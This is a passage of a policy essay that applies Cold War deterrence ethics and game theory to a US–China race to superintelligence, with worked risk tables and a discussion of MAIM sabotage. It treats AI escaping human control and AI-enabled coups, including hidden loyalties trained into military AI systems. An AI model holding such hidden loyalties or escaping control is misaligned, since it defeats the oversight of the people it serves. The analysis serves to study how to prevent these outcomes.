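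### Can repeated dealings hold the two sides back?

Abraham and colleagues consider two countries racing to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. They assume that exactly one of the two will develop it, though the other can still benefit by adopting it. Each country chooses between a normal pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. If either goes faster, both suffer a shared loss. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the extra benefit a country expects from speeding up alone is greater than that loss, and a stag hunt if it is smaller. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a country that speeds up alone raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 80 per cent. Its expected extra benefit is 24, so both countries will speed up if the shared loss is below 24.

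This model assumes that the shared loss is the same whether one country speeds up or both do, so holding back is never the best response to a rival that has already sped up. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that further work could change, and the 36 per cent table shows that the assumption makes a large difference.

They also look at what happens when the countries choose repeatedly. Cold War governments could punish cheating because they could always build more missiles the next year. The threat of punishment can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, but it loses its force once a rival has superintelligence. To continue the example, let the shared cost be 10, so that a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each round of joint restraint brings 1 unit more than a round of joint racing, and a country that cheats gets 3 units more for one round,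 after which both race for ever. Under their formula, restraint is the better choice only if the chance of superintelligence arriving in any given round is below about 40 per cent. An agreement might thus work well for years and collapse just when both sides think superintelligence is near.

A larger shared risk makes cooperation easier to sustain. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, likewise finds that including risks that accumulate over time could create the conditions for cooperation.

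### Was shared ruin really new?

By the 1980s, people were familiar with the idea that the winner of a nuclear war might die along with the loser. In December 1983, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published calculations suggesting that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and freeze much of the land for weeks or months, which they called nuclear winter. Sagan pointed out that even if a first strike destroyed every enemy missile, the attacker's own people might then die of cold and hunger.

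Other scientists soon predicted milder effects, and scientists still disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. A 2022 study led by Lili Xia estimated that more than five billion people could starve after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. The prospect of nuclear winter seems to have influenced some leaders. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, later said that knowing about it had been a great stimulus to act.

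Gorbachev had also heard the idea that a common enemy might unite the superpowers. At their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985, Ronald Reagan asked him whether the Soviet Union would help if the United States were attacked from outer space. Gorbachev recalled saying there was no doubt about it, and Reagan replying that the Americans would do the same. Reagan repeated the idea to high-school students that December and to the United Nations two years later.

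Some earlier weapons also threatened the country developing them. Stafford and colleagues note that pathogens escaped from Soviet biological weapons laboratories several times. In 1979 a leak of anthrax spores from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so the outbreak ended, but an escaped smallpox strain might have reached other countries.

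Rendall and colleagues' distinction between two old dangers and a new one is therefore slightly too neat if the new one is simply that everybody might lose. But the danger from AI has two other features that are harder to find in the Cold War. First, a superintelligence could ruin both sides in peacetime because one of them had won the race, whereas a government that won the nuclear arms race could avoid nuclear winter by never firing. Second, a superintelligence could exploit the quarrel between the two sides, which nuclear winter could not. Reagan's invaders might have exploited the quarrel between Washington and Moscow, but neither superpower would have been paying to build them in the hope that they would fight on its side.

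### What if only one government believes it?

A serious weakness in the argument for joint restraint is that the tables, like Abraham and colleagues' model, assume both governments have the same estimate of the risk. Suppose instead that Country A thinks the chance of losing control is 20 per cent and Country B thinks it is 5 per cent. The numbers below show what each government expects, given its own estimate.

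| A believes 20 per cent, B believes 5 per cent | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −26, 5 |
| **A builds** | −10, −14 | −18, −4.5 |

B sees an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with a prize worth having, so it builds regardless of what A does. A knows this and builds as well, since it prefers −18 to −26. One sceptical government is therefore enough to start a race that the other considers disastrous. Even if both governments believe in the 20 per cent risk, A may still build if it wrongly suspects that B doubts it. A could count B's data centres much more easily than it could find out what B's leaders really thought.

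An optimist might even see no dilemma. If the risk seems tiny and the benefit of winning seems much greater than the harm of losing, both governments could prefer a race to joint restraint.

Rendall and colleagues expect such scepticism, because politicians have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They also point out that when several developers judge the danger separately, the least cautious one may decide the result for everybody. If ten developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead. A 2020 survey counted 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence. Some were run by people who dismissed safety concerns, though few of the projects could have afforded to compete with the leading companies.

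Even people who understand the risk may ignore it when they see a rival pulling ahead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Unsafe choices built up a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. The researchers found that early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe choices, and that attitudes to risk alone could not explain those choices. Participants bore all the risk of their own unsafe choices, but in a real race some of the harm would fall on others, so a selfish player would have even less reason to be careful.

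Agreeing that superintelligence is dangerous might not be enough either, because a government could accept the danger and still trust itself to handle it. Suppose each country thinks its own programme has a 5 per cent chance of losing control and its rival's has a 20 per cent chance. Each then expects 5 from building alone. If the other builds, it expects −10.5 from joining the race and −26 from staying out. Building looks better in both cases, and each government can tell itself that the world will be safer if the more careful side wins. Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead is somewhat like this. But the two governments cannot both be the more careful one, and if the true risk is 20 per cent for each, the expected result of racing is −18 for both.

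## How does the Cold War calculation come out for AI?

So far we have looked at what each government would choose for its own benefit. In the early 1980s, several philosophers asked which nuclear policy would be best for everyone, including people in neutral countries and people not yet born. They compared how bad nuclear war and Soviet domination would be, and how likely each was under each policy. We can apply the same method to AI, but the philosophers assumed that domination would eventually end, which was reasonable for the Soviet Union but may be wrong for a government with superintelligence.

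### Lackey's factor of fifteen

Lackey (1985), in *Immoral Risks*, restated his 1982 argument against nuclear deterrence. If the United States kept its deterrent and the deterrent failed, the most likely result was a two-sided nuclear war. If it disarmed alone, it might still suffer a nuclear attack, but the attack would be one-sided. Lackey estimated that the two-sided war would kill at least fifteen times as many people. Deterrence would therefore save lives on average only if it cut the chance of a nuclear attack by a factor of more than fifteen, for example from 15 per cent to below 1 per cent. Lackey did not believe it cut the chance by that much, so he concluded that utilitarians, who judge a policy by its total effect on everyone's welfare, should reject deterrence.

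Russell Hardin and Gregory Kavka published replies to Lackey in the summer of 1983. Hardin compared unilateral disarmament with disarmament by both sides, an option that Lackey's factor of fifteen leaves out. Lackey (1983) answered both critics in the same issue of the journal, in *Disarmament Revisited*.

Lackey also argued that because nuclear retaliation would be so terrible, a government could threaten it only if it was nearly certain that the threat would work. Kavka later objected, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, that the acceptable risk also depends on how bad the thing is that the threat prevents. The factor of fifteen has the same gap, since it counts deaths and leaves out Soviet domination. Lackey knew this, but he thought deaths mattered most and dealt with dangers such as nuclear blackmail elsewhere.

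For AI, the factor would be close to one, because a superintelligence that escaped from a Chinese laboratory could do as much harm as one from an American laboratory. If the United States held back alone, such a disaster might become less likely, but it would be no smaller. Lackey's argument for giving up the bomb therefore offers much less support for giving up the AI race.

### Kavka's rule for choosing between disasters

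Kavka accepted that nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination, but he did not think anyone had numbers for the harms and probabilities that were reliable enough to multiply. The maximin rule needs no such numbers because it chooses the policy whose worst possible result is least bad. But it would favour disarmament even if nuclear war were extremely unlikely and domination almost certain, which is hard to accept.

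Kavka's Disaster Avoidance Principle, which McMahan quotes and explains, applies to people who can say which disaster is worse and which is more likely, but not by how much. Under it, they should choose the policy with the smallest chance of any disaster. Kavka thought that policy was deterrence, because he believed nuclear war was less likely under deterrence than Soviet domination would be after disarmament.

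McMahan pointed out that this comparison is incomplete, because either policy could lead to either disaster. Suppose deterrence carries a 3 per cent chance of war and a 2 per cent chance of domination, while disarmament carries a 0.5 per cent chance of war and a 4 per cent chance of domination. Kavka's assumption holds, since war under deterrence is less likely than domination under disarmament. But the total chance of disaster is 5 per cent under deterrence and 4.5 per cent under disarmament, so his own rule would favour disarming. Supporters of deterrence could not easily reply that domination was impossible while the West kept its weapons, because they had often argued that small weaknesses in the American arsenal could let the Soviet Union force a surrender.

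Kavka conceded that if nuclear war was likely under deterrence, there was little hope of avoiding all disasters and it was better to aim for the lesser one. Conversely, McMahan conceded that if disarmament made Soviet domination almost certain, it might be rational to keep the deterrent.

McMahan's rule was that a policy is better if it reduces the chance of a very bad outcome, even if it raises the chance of a much less bad one. This holds only if the increase is not significantly larger than the reduction and the policy has no other bad effects that outweigh the benefit. He thought that disarmament combined with a strong non-nuclear defence met these conditions and was better than the deterrent of his time. He did not claim it was the best policy, and suggested that a small arsenal meant only to deter nuclear attack might be better than either.

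McMahan's argument worked best if deterrence carried a substantial risk of nuclear war. If the risk was already tiny, disarmament could hardly reduce it, but could still make domination much more likely. In 1983, McMahan saw a significant chance of nuclear war within about 30 years. No such war happened, which is weak evidence that the risk was lower than he feared. Anyone who puts the risk from AI above 10 per cent, as Hubinger does, thinks there is a large risk to reduce.

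### Why extinction seemed worse than Soviet rule

McMahan rested his case on future generations, arguing that it was much more important for them to exist than to escape Soviet rule. Some supporters of deterrence disagreed. They said that if a nuclear war ended humanity, the people who were never born would lose nothing, whereas people born under Soviet rule would suffer.

McMahan answered with an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A Soviet conquest would change how people lived, and so whom they met, whom they married and when they had children. Eventually everyone alive would be someone who would never have been born without the conquest. As long as these people had lives worth living, they could not say that Soviet rule had made them worse off. The reason to spare future generations from Soviet rule must therefore be mainly that a free world is better than an unfree one, rather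 than that Soviet rule would harm particular people. But McMahan thought that if we are comparing whole worlds, a world of people with worthwhile lives under Soviet rule is better than a world with no people, especially as Soviet domination "could not be expected to last forever".

He also tried to show that there is a moral reason to create people who would be happy. Most of us think it would be wrong to create someone whose life would be utterly miserable, because it would be bad for that person. If so, creating someone with a good life must be good for that person, and we normally have some reason to do people good. Many philosophers reject this last step. McMahan saw that the argument could imply that an enormous population with barely tolerable lives is better than a smaller, flourishing one, and he avoided this by giving quality of life priority over numbers. He also feared extinction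 because it would end the development of human culture, and because expecting it would make many of our present projects pointless.

Sinnott-Armstrong reported a simpler version of the argument, which is that many more people are yet to be born than are alive now, so the harm of a nuclear war to all of them would be much greater than the harm of Soviet domination "for some temporary period". Arthur Compton had apparently felt the same about the risk of igniting the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote him as saying it was better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

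How bad tyranny is compared with extinction depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose that humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years, and that life under tyranny is half as valuable as life without it. A century of tyranny would then destroy 0.5 per cent of the value of the future, permanent tyranny would destroy 50 per cent, and extinction would destroy all of it.

### Could AI make a dictatorship permanent?

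Dictatorships end because rulers die and their successors want something different, because soldiers refuse to fire on crowds, or because rival countries outgrow them. Three elderly Soviet leaders died in less than two and a half years before Gorbachev took over in March 1985, and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of 1991. McMahan doubted that the Soviet Union could have controlled the United States even after forcing it to surrender, because the country was large and its people were united in hostility to Soviet communism.

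Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could let a regime overcome such weaknesses. Lock-in means making a political order so durable that later generations cannot undo it. A regime could store a detailed record of its aims in many places and keep every copy intact with error-correcting methods that computers already use. It could have AI systems interpret and enforce those aims, and regularly compare the systems with older copies to detect any change. AI systems do not age, and if they also replaced soldiers, police and officials, the regime would no longer need much cooperation from its people. Finnveden and colleagues concluded that such institutions could pursue almost any set of aims for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

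They were writing about what would be technically possible, and did not claim that anyone was likely to do it. A ruler would need control of the whole world, or nearly all of it, because a strong rival could still bring the regime down. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect the country that came second, that much control would be hard to get. A ruler with the power to make a regime permanent might choose not to, or might change it later.

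Still, on the figures above, even a 1 per cent chance that Chinese domination would be permanent adds as much expected harm as a guaranteed century of it. This is the best reason to weigh domination more heavily now than McMahan did. *Nuclear fallacy*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, puts the point more strongly, describing the winner's monopoly as "near infinity for the winner and fatal for the loser".

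Lock-in also requires AI that reliably obeys its owner for a very long time. Rendall and colleagues think that once a system might be strong enough to disarm a nuclear power, the main question is whether humans would stay in control at all. People who fear permanent Chinese rule are therefore assuming that China would quickly work out how to keep such AI obedient, which nobody has yet done.

McMahan thinks extinction would be far worse than domination partly because domination could end. That reason fails if domination is permanent. But permanence does not make domination worse than extinction, since people under a permanent tyranny might still have lives worth living, and most of us would probably choose such a life over none.

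### Would China want to rule, and would an American victory prevent tyranny?

Some scholars doubt that China wants to dominate the world. For a 2025 article, *What Does China Want?*, David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan examined thousands of official Chinese articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping. They concluded that China's aims were limited and mainly concerned its borders, sovereignty, economic relations and regime survival. But Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden administration, used Communist Party documents in *The Long Game* (2021) to argue that China has long had a strategy to displace the United States as the leading power.

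Even Doshi's conclusion falls well short of permanent rule over every other country. But China's current statements and actions are limited evidence of what its leaders would want if domination became easy and safe. A government that could disarm every rival might do so simply because it feared what they would do otherwise.

An American victory would also give a few people unusual power. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI able to overwhelm foreign armies would give whoever controlled it, perhaps one company, one project leader or one part of the government, a similar advantage over everyone else in the United States. A successful coup would become much more likely, and the courts, Congress and voters would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the AI. Soldiers are supposed to refuse illegal orders, and Katzke and Futerman think a safe system would likewise have to put constitutional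 principles above its operators' instructions. A race makes this harder because it encourages developers to work fast and in secret, with little public oversight.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how such a coup might happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone inside an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later adopted. A small group could also keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan a coup or attack military computers. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, checking them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful systems so that each can watch the others.

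Nobody can say how likely such a coup is. American institutions have survived for more than two centuries, and a Chinese victory is surely more likely to lead to dictatorship, since China is already a one-party state. But because a coup is possible, racing doesn't guarantee that a country will avoid tyranny, even if it wins and keeps control of its AI.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose that either the United States or China will eventually build the first superintelligence, and that nobody can undo the result. Let q be the chance that the United States is first. Let a be the chance that an American system escapes control if it comes first, and let b be the same chance for a Chinese system. The chance of losing control is then qa + (1 − q)b. If China is first and keeps control of its system, it dominates the United States, and the chance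 of that is (1 − q)(1 − b).

This example compares three policies. If both countries race, the United States has an 80 per cent chance of being first. Its chance of losing control of its system is 20 per cent, and China's is 25 per cent. If the United States slows down alone, its own risk falls to 10 per cent, but its chance of being first falls to 50 per cent. If both slow down equally, the American lead is unchanged and each country's risk falls to 10 per cent.

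| Policy | q | a | b | Loss of control | Chinese domination | US first and in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 21% | 15% | 64% |
| Unilateral restraint | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 17.5% | 37.5% | 45% |
| Joint restraint | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10% | 18% | 72% |

Unilateral restraint halves the United States' own risk, but it lowers the total chance of losing control by only 3.5 percentage points, because the less careful Chinese project becomes more likely to finish first. It also raises the chance of Chinese domination by 22.5 points. Racing is therefore better than unilateral restraint if domination is more than about 0.16 times (3.5 ÷ 22.5) as bad as losing control.

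Joint restraint cuts the chance of losing control by 11 percentage points compared with racing. It raises the chance of domination by 3 points, only because a more careful China is more likely to end up with an AI that obeys it. Racing is better than joint restraint only if domination is more than about 3.7 times (11 ÷ 3) as bad as losing control. If losing control means extinction, life under Chinese rule would have to be much worse than no life at all.

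The answer depends on whether domination would be permanent. In the earlier illustration, a century of domination was 0.005 times as bad as extinction. That is far below 0.16, so the United States should hold back even if China does not. Permanent domination was 0.5 times as bad as extinction. In that case, the United States should race if China is racing, but it should still prefer an agreement under which both hold back.

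Between 0.16 and 3.7, both countries can end up racing even if both know it is a bad idea. *Nuclear fallacy* calls this the "suicide region", where Washington and Beijing understand that the technology is unsafe but each fears the other's success more. Aschenbrenner thinks they will stay there, and calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" in a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. The subtitle of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more hopeful, suggesting that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

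The Cold War philosophers would have agreed more about AI than they did about nuclear weapons. Kavka's rule favours joint restraint, which has a 28 per cent total chance of disaster, compared with 36 per cent for racing and 55 per cent for unilateral restraint. McMahan's rule also favours joint restraint over racing, because joint restraint greatly reduces the worse danger and slightly increases the lesser one. But his rule would not support unilateral restraint in this example, because the chance of domination rises more than six times as much as the chance of losing control falls. Maximin cannot rank the three policies, because all of them could end in loss of control.

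The example assumes that China would dominate the United States whenever it came first and kept control. Nuclear deterrence might prevent that, or China might not want to dominate. If either possibility halves the chance of domination in that case, both thresholds double, to about 0.31 and 7.3. If the chance falls to a quarter, the lower threshold becomes 0.62, and unilateral restraint is better than racing even if domination would be permanent and half as bad as extinction.

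The possibility that the American winner becomes a dictatorship also strengthens the case for joint restraint. Suppose that an American victory leads to a permanent dictatorship 20 per cent of the time after a secretive race and 10 per cent of the time after a slower, more open programme, and that such a dictatorship is as bad as Chinese domination. The total chance of tyranny is then about 28 per cent with racing and 25 per cent with joint restraint. Joint restraint now carries a lower risk of both tyranny and losing control, so it is better than racing however bad tyranny is. Unilateral restraint still carries a 42 per cent chance of tyranny, and racing is better than unilateral restraint if tyranny is more than about a quarter as bad as losing control.

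### Whose losses count?

A government that cares mainly about its own survival may weigh these dangers differently from humanity as a whole. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government about to build superintelligence. It sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it goes ahead, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it stops. Either human extinction or Chinese military supremacy would end American independence, so the government treats them as equally bad and goes ahead.

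If a Chinese system has the same 10 per cent chance of escaping control, then by going ahead the United States raises humanity's total chance of losing control from 2 to 10 per cent to remove an 18 per cent chance of Chinese domination. That is worth doing only if domination is more than 0.44 times as bad as losing control. A person in Brazil or Nigeria might reasonably think it is much less bad than that, particularly if one foreign power already has great influence over their country. McMahan made a similar point about the Soviet Union, suggesting that being a dissident was probably no worse in communist Poland than it had been in Iran under the American-backed Shah.

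By 1985, Lackey had moved from counting deaths to asking who had the right to impose such risks. He calculated that the five countries practising nuclear deterrence had 33 per cent of the world's population. Most of the people who might die in a nuclear winter therefore lived in countries without nuclear weapons, which could not threaten anyone in return. The United States and China now have about a fifth of the world's population, so an AI race would impose its risks on an even larger majority outside the competing countries.

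Kavka rejected the idea that a policy must benefit every group it puts at risk. Societies allow cars although they endanger people who never drive. He also argued that someone trapped in a room with dynamite may throw it out of the window, even if it might injure a passer-by. But he defended such choices where harm to others was highly unlikely and the total benefits were greater than the harms. A developer that thinks its AI has a 10 or 20 per cent chance of killing everyone cannot rely on that defence.

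Many Americans would also prefer a slower pace. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that 63 per cent told Pew in February 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 per cent too slowly. The paper's author used an AI agent to look up the polls. People who want slower progress do not necessarily want their own country to slow down alone, so the poll does not show which of the three policies they would choose.

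### How good are the numbers?

Published estimates of the danger vary widely. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". He and Hubinger are only two people, both at Anthropic. In a survey of AI researchers in late 2023, the median estimate was 5 per cent for AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 10 per cent when the question specifically mentioned humans failing to control advanced AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among experts and 0.38 per cent among people with strong forecasting records.

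None of these figures can directly replace a or b in the example, because they cover different outcomes and periods, and they mix the chance that someone builds superintelligence with the chance that it escapes control. They also don't show how much the danger would fall if one or both countries slowed down, which a government needs to know to choose a policy. Anthropic found flaws in more than 10 per cent of its training tasks, which suggests that extra time would help but doesn't show how much.

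If every risk in the table were ten times smaller, racing would be better than unilateral restraint as long as domination was more than about 0.012 times as bad as losing control. People who disagree about whether the United States should slow down alone may therefore be disagreeing about how dangerous AI is. The threshold for joint restraint would stay at 3.7, because joint restraint would still halve the American risk and leave the lead unchanged. Even someone who thinks the danger is small therefore has a reason to agree to joint restraint.

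But an agreement might affect the lead, and the result is very sensitive to that. The table below keeps the original risks and changes only the chance that the United States is first under joint restraint.

| Chance US is first | Loss of control | Chinese domination | Racing is better if domination is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 10% | 13.5% | never better |
| 80% | 10% | 18% | 3.7 times as bad |
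| 70% | 10% | 27% | 0.92 times as bad |
| 50% | 10% | 45% | 0.37 times as bad |

An agreement that eliminated the United States' whole advantage would be worse than racing for anyone who thought permanent Chinese rule half as bad as extinction. If the risks were ten times smaller, the lead would matter even more. A drop from 80 to 79 per cent in the chance of being first would lower the threshold from 3.7 to about 0.85. American negotiators would therefore have good reason to care about seemingly minor details, such as how many computer chips each side could keep.

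The effect of unilateral restraint on the chance of being first is just as uncertain. In the main example, restraint cuts that chance from 80 to 50 per cent. If it cut the chance only to 70 per cent, the threshold for racing would rise from 0.16 to 0.87, and restraint might be the better choice even against a permanent tyranny. Epoch estimates that America has a seven-month lead, which suggests that a pause of a few weeks would reduce its chance of being first only slightly, while a pause of six months might reduce it a great deal. But nobody knows how much of the remaining lead would matter when someone built superintelligence.

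The example also leaves out war. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in fighting. Counting the risk of war would make racing look worse, but it could also make restraint look worse, because one side might attack if it discovered the other cheating.

Cheating could matter even without a war. If China promised to slow down but secretly carried on, the United States would face the same odds as under unilateral restraint. If domination and loss of control are equally bad, an agreement is better than racing only if the chance of undetected Chinese cheating is below about 30 per cent. If domination is twice as bad as loss of control, the chance must be below about 11 per cent.

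## Can the threat of attack keep the peace as it did with nuclear weapons?

A government that fears cheating may trust threats more than agreements. During the Cold War, neither superpower trusted the other's intentions, but each expected a nuclear attack to bring devastating retaliation. Some strategists want to use threats in a similar way to stop a race for superintelligence.

### Why nuclear threats worked

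Nuclear forces had to deter an act that was easy to recognise. From the early 1970s, American satellites could detect the heat of a missile launch almost at once, about half an hour before a missile from the Soviet Union could reach the United States. The missile's path would show where it had come from, and American submarines could strike back even if the attack destroyed everything on land. A Soviet leader considering a first strike therefore knew that the Americans would identify the attacker and still be able to retaliate.

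Nuclear threats deterred only a narrow range of acts. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, when Israel almost certainly had nuclear weapons, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. In both cases the attackers correctly expected that a limited war would not lead to nuclear retaliation. Neither superpower treated the other's growing nuclear stockpile as a reason to launch its own weapons.

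The AI policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective. Besides those already mentioned, the conditions include weapons that stay under their owner's control and leaders on both sides who understand the threat. Wildeford and Delaney think that four of the seven are missing for AI and the other three are doubtful.

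### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, a name modeled on mutual assured destruction. Each state would expect its rivals to sabotage any project that could give it sole control of superintelligence, and so would not start one.

A state would begin with espionage, to find out how far its rival had got. If it was alarmed, it could secretly tamper with the rival's work, for example by spoiling a training run. It could then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then to physical strikes on the data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Moving gradually would give the rival several chances to back down. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) adds grimmer possibilities,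 such as assassinating leading researchers or exploding a nuclear weapon high above the United States to wreck its electronics.

Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter fully automated AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion and compared to Russian roulette. A rival would have reason to sabotage it because the country attempting it might either dominate everyone else or lose control of the result.

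### Stopping a project instead of punishing an attack

If the Soviet Union had launched a nuclear attack, the United States could still have retaliated. A threat to retaliate may be useless against a country with superintelligence, since a decisive advantage would put that country beyond retaliation. MAIM therefore has to stop a superintelligence project before it succeeds.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that critics such as Wildeford and Delaney judge MAIM by the wrong standard. They argue that a country may give up a project if it expects someone to ruin it, so MAIM does not depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out an attack. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

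Attacks on nuclear programmes have had mixed results. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then began a larger, secret programme. After Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, Syria did not rebuild it. But Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with when their programmes were attacked. No country is known to have bombed a nuclear-armed rival in peacetime to stop it from developing a new weapon.

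To work between nuclear powers, MAIM needs a line that both sides understand, a way to detect early that someone has crossed it, and sabotage that works.

### Could a rival tell when to act?

Wildeford and Delaney warn that a country could approach superintelligence in steps so small that no single one seemed worth a war. David Abecassis makes a similar point in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence. He notes that a model trained to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, even if nobody plans to have AI build better AI. Ordinary commercial progress would thus keep bringing companies closer to the line that is meant to trigger an attack.

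Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without specifying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems to want to test the threat. But an attack of that kind, such as blacking out a country, is rare and obvious. Companies improve their AI models every few months, and a government facing a vague threat would not know which improvement would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect continuing talks between governments to make this clearer.

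They also disagree with Abecassis about timing. He worries that a recursion could finish before a rival had identified it and responded, while they say that most projections have it taking months or years. If a spy agency had a 30 per cent chance each month of recognising a recursion, it would have an 88 per cent chance of recognising one that took six months, but only a 30 per cent chance if it took one month.

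Inspections would improve those odds, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but would first need a believable threat to get the inspections.

Spies can also raise false alarms. In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja discuss the risk of premature attacks based on poor intelligence, a concern they attribute to *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). If one in ten large AI projects were really a bid for dominance, and spies correctly identified 90 per cent of these but also raised the alarm about 20 per cent of the harmless ones, two-thirds of their alarms would be false.

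Hendrycks and Khoja say that this danger comes from racing to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that governments would spy on each other and fear the worst anyway. But a government that had promised to sabotage suspicious projects would find it harder to wait for better evidence. American officers could take the time to check the false alarm of 1979 because their submarines could retaliate even if the attack was real, whereas a government that waited too long to stop a recursion might not get another chance.

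### Would sabotage be enough?

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a determined country. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and could go back to a saved version if something went wrong. He notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. He reports that in tabletop exercises about AI races, the two sides commonly sabotage each other and both keep making progress, but more slowly.

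Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident. They say that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and that powerful states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. Protecting data centres and chip supplies would take time and money, which would itself slow a country down.

Rehman and colleagues raise a problem that remains even if sabotage works. A country loses its programme whether it halts voluntarily or carries on and is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth 100 to a country, the attempt uses resources worth 10, and giving up is worth 0. The country should then carry on unless sabotage has more than a 90 per cent chance of succeeding.

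Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats could still push a country towards less dangerous methods. If a slower programme that nobody would sabotage is worth 40, the country should switch to it once sabotage of the faster one is more than 50 per cent likely to succeed. MAIM is therefore more promising for changing how states build AI than for making them stop.

A rival could also threaten to do more than ruin the project. If it could inflict a further loss of 50 on any country that raced, giving up would be better once sabotage had more than a 40 per cent chance of succeeding. Abecassis thinks MAIM would probably have to rely on this sort of punishment, which is more likely to escalate.

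A country threatened with attack can threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on a data centre would be even riskier. Delaney notes that if China fired its long-range missiles at the United States, the Americans would apparently have no way to know that the warheads were not nuclear. Chinese leaders might decide that they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war, and their threat to attack would then fail to deter the United States.

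Secret sabotage is less likely to provoke retaliation, but it is a poor warning. Hendrycks and Khoja want early sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far. That works only if the rival knows who did it and why, but a company whose training run failed might blame its own engineers.

Under MAIM, states would also leave their AI projects somewhat exposed to attack. The superpowers accepted something similar in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile defences. But weak computer security would also make the models easier to steal.

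Delaney later estimated how likely the scheme is to work. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months and, if that happens, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that the scheme works. The same estimates, which are rough personal judgements, imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down.

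### The trap for the country in the lead

Katzke and Futerman think the danger of attack is a reason not to race. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. China would then have a reason to attack an American project before it was finished. It might hope that a cyberattack, a conventional strike or even a few small nuclear weapons could wipe out the American lead without provoking full retaliation.

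They argue that the United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three situations. The first is that its rivals are unaware of what superintelligence could do, in which case they would not be racing for it and the United States would not need to race either. The second is that the United States keeps the project secret, though rivals could notice its electricity use, its supply chains and the movements of its researchers. The third is that China expects to win, which would require a race so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

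Espionage makes the problem worse. The United States gains little by racing if China can steal its research and keep pace, but if China can't steal it, China may feel that it has to attack. The healthy lead that Aschenbrenner wants also gives China more reason to attack as it grows.

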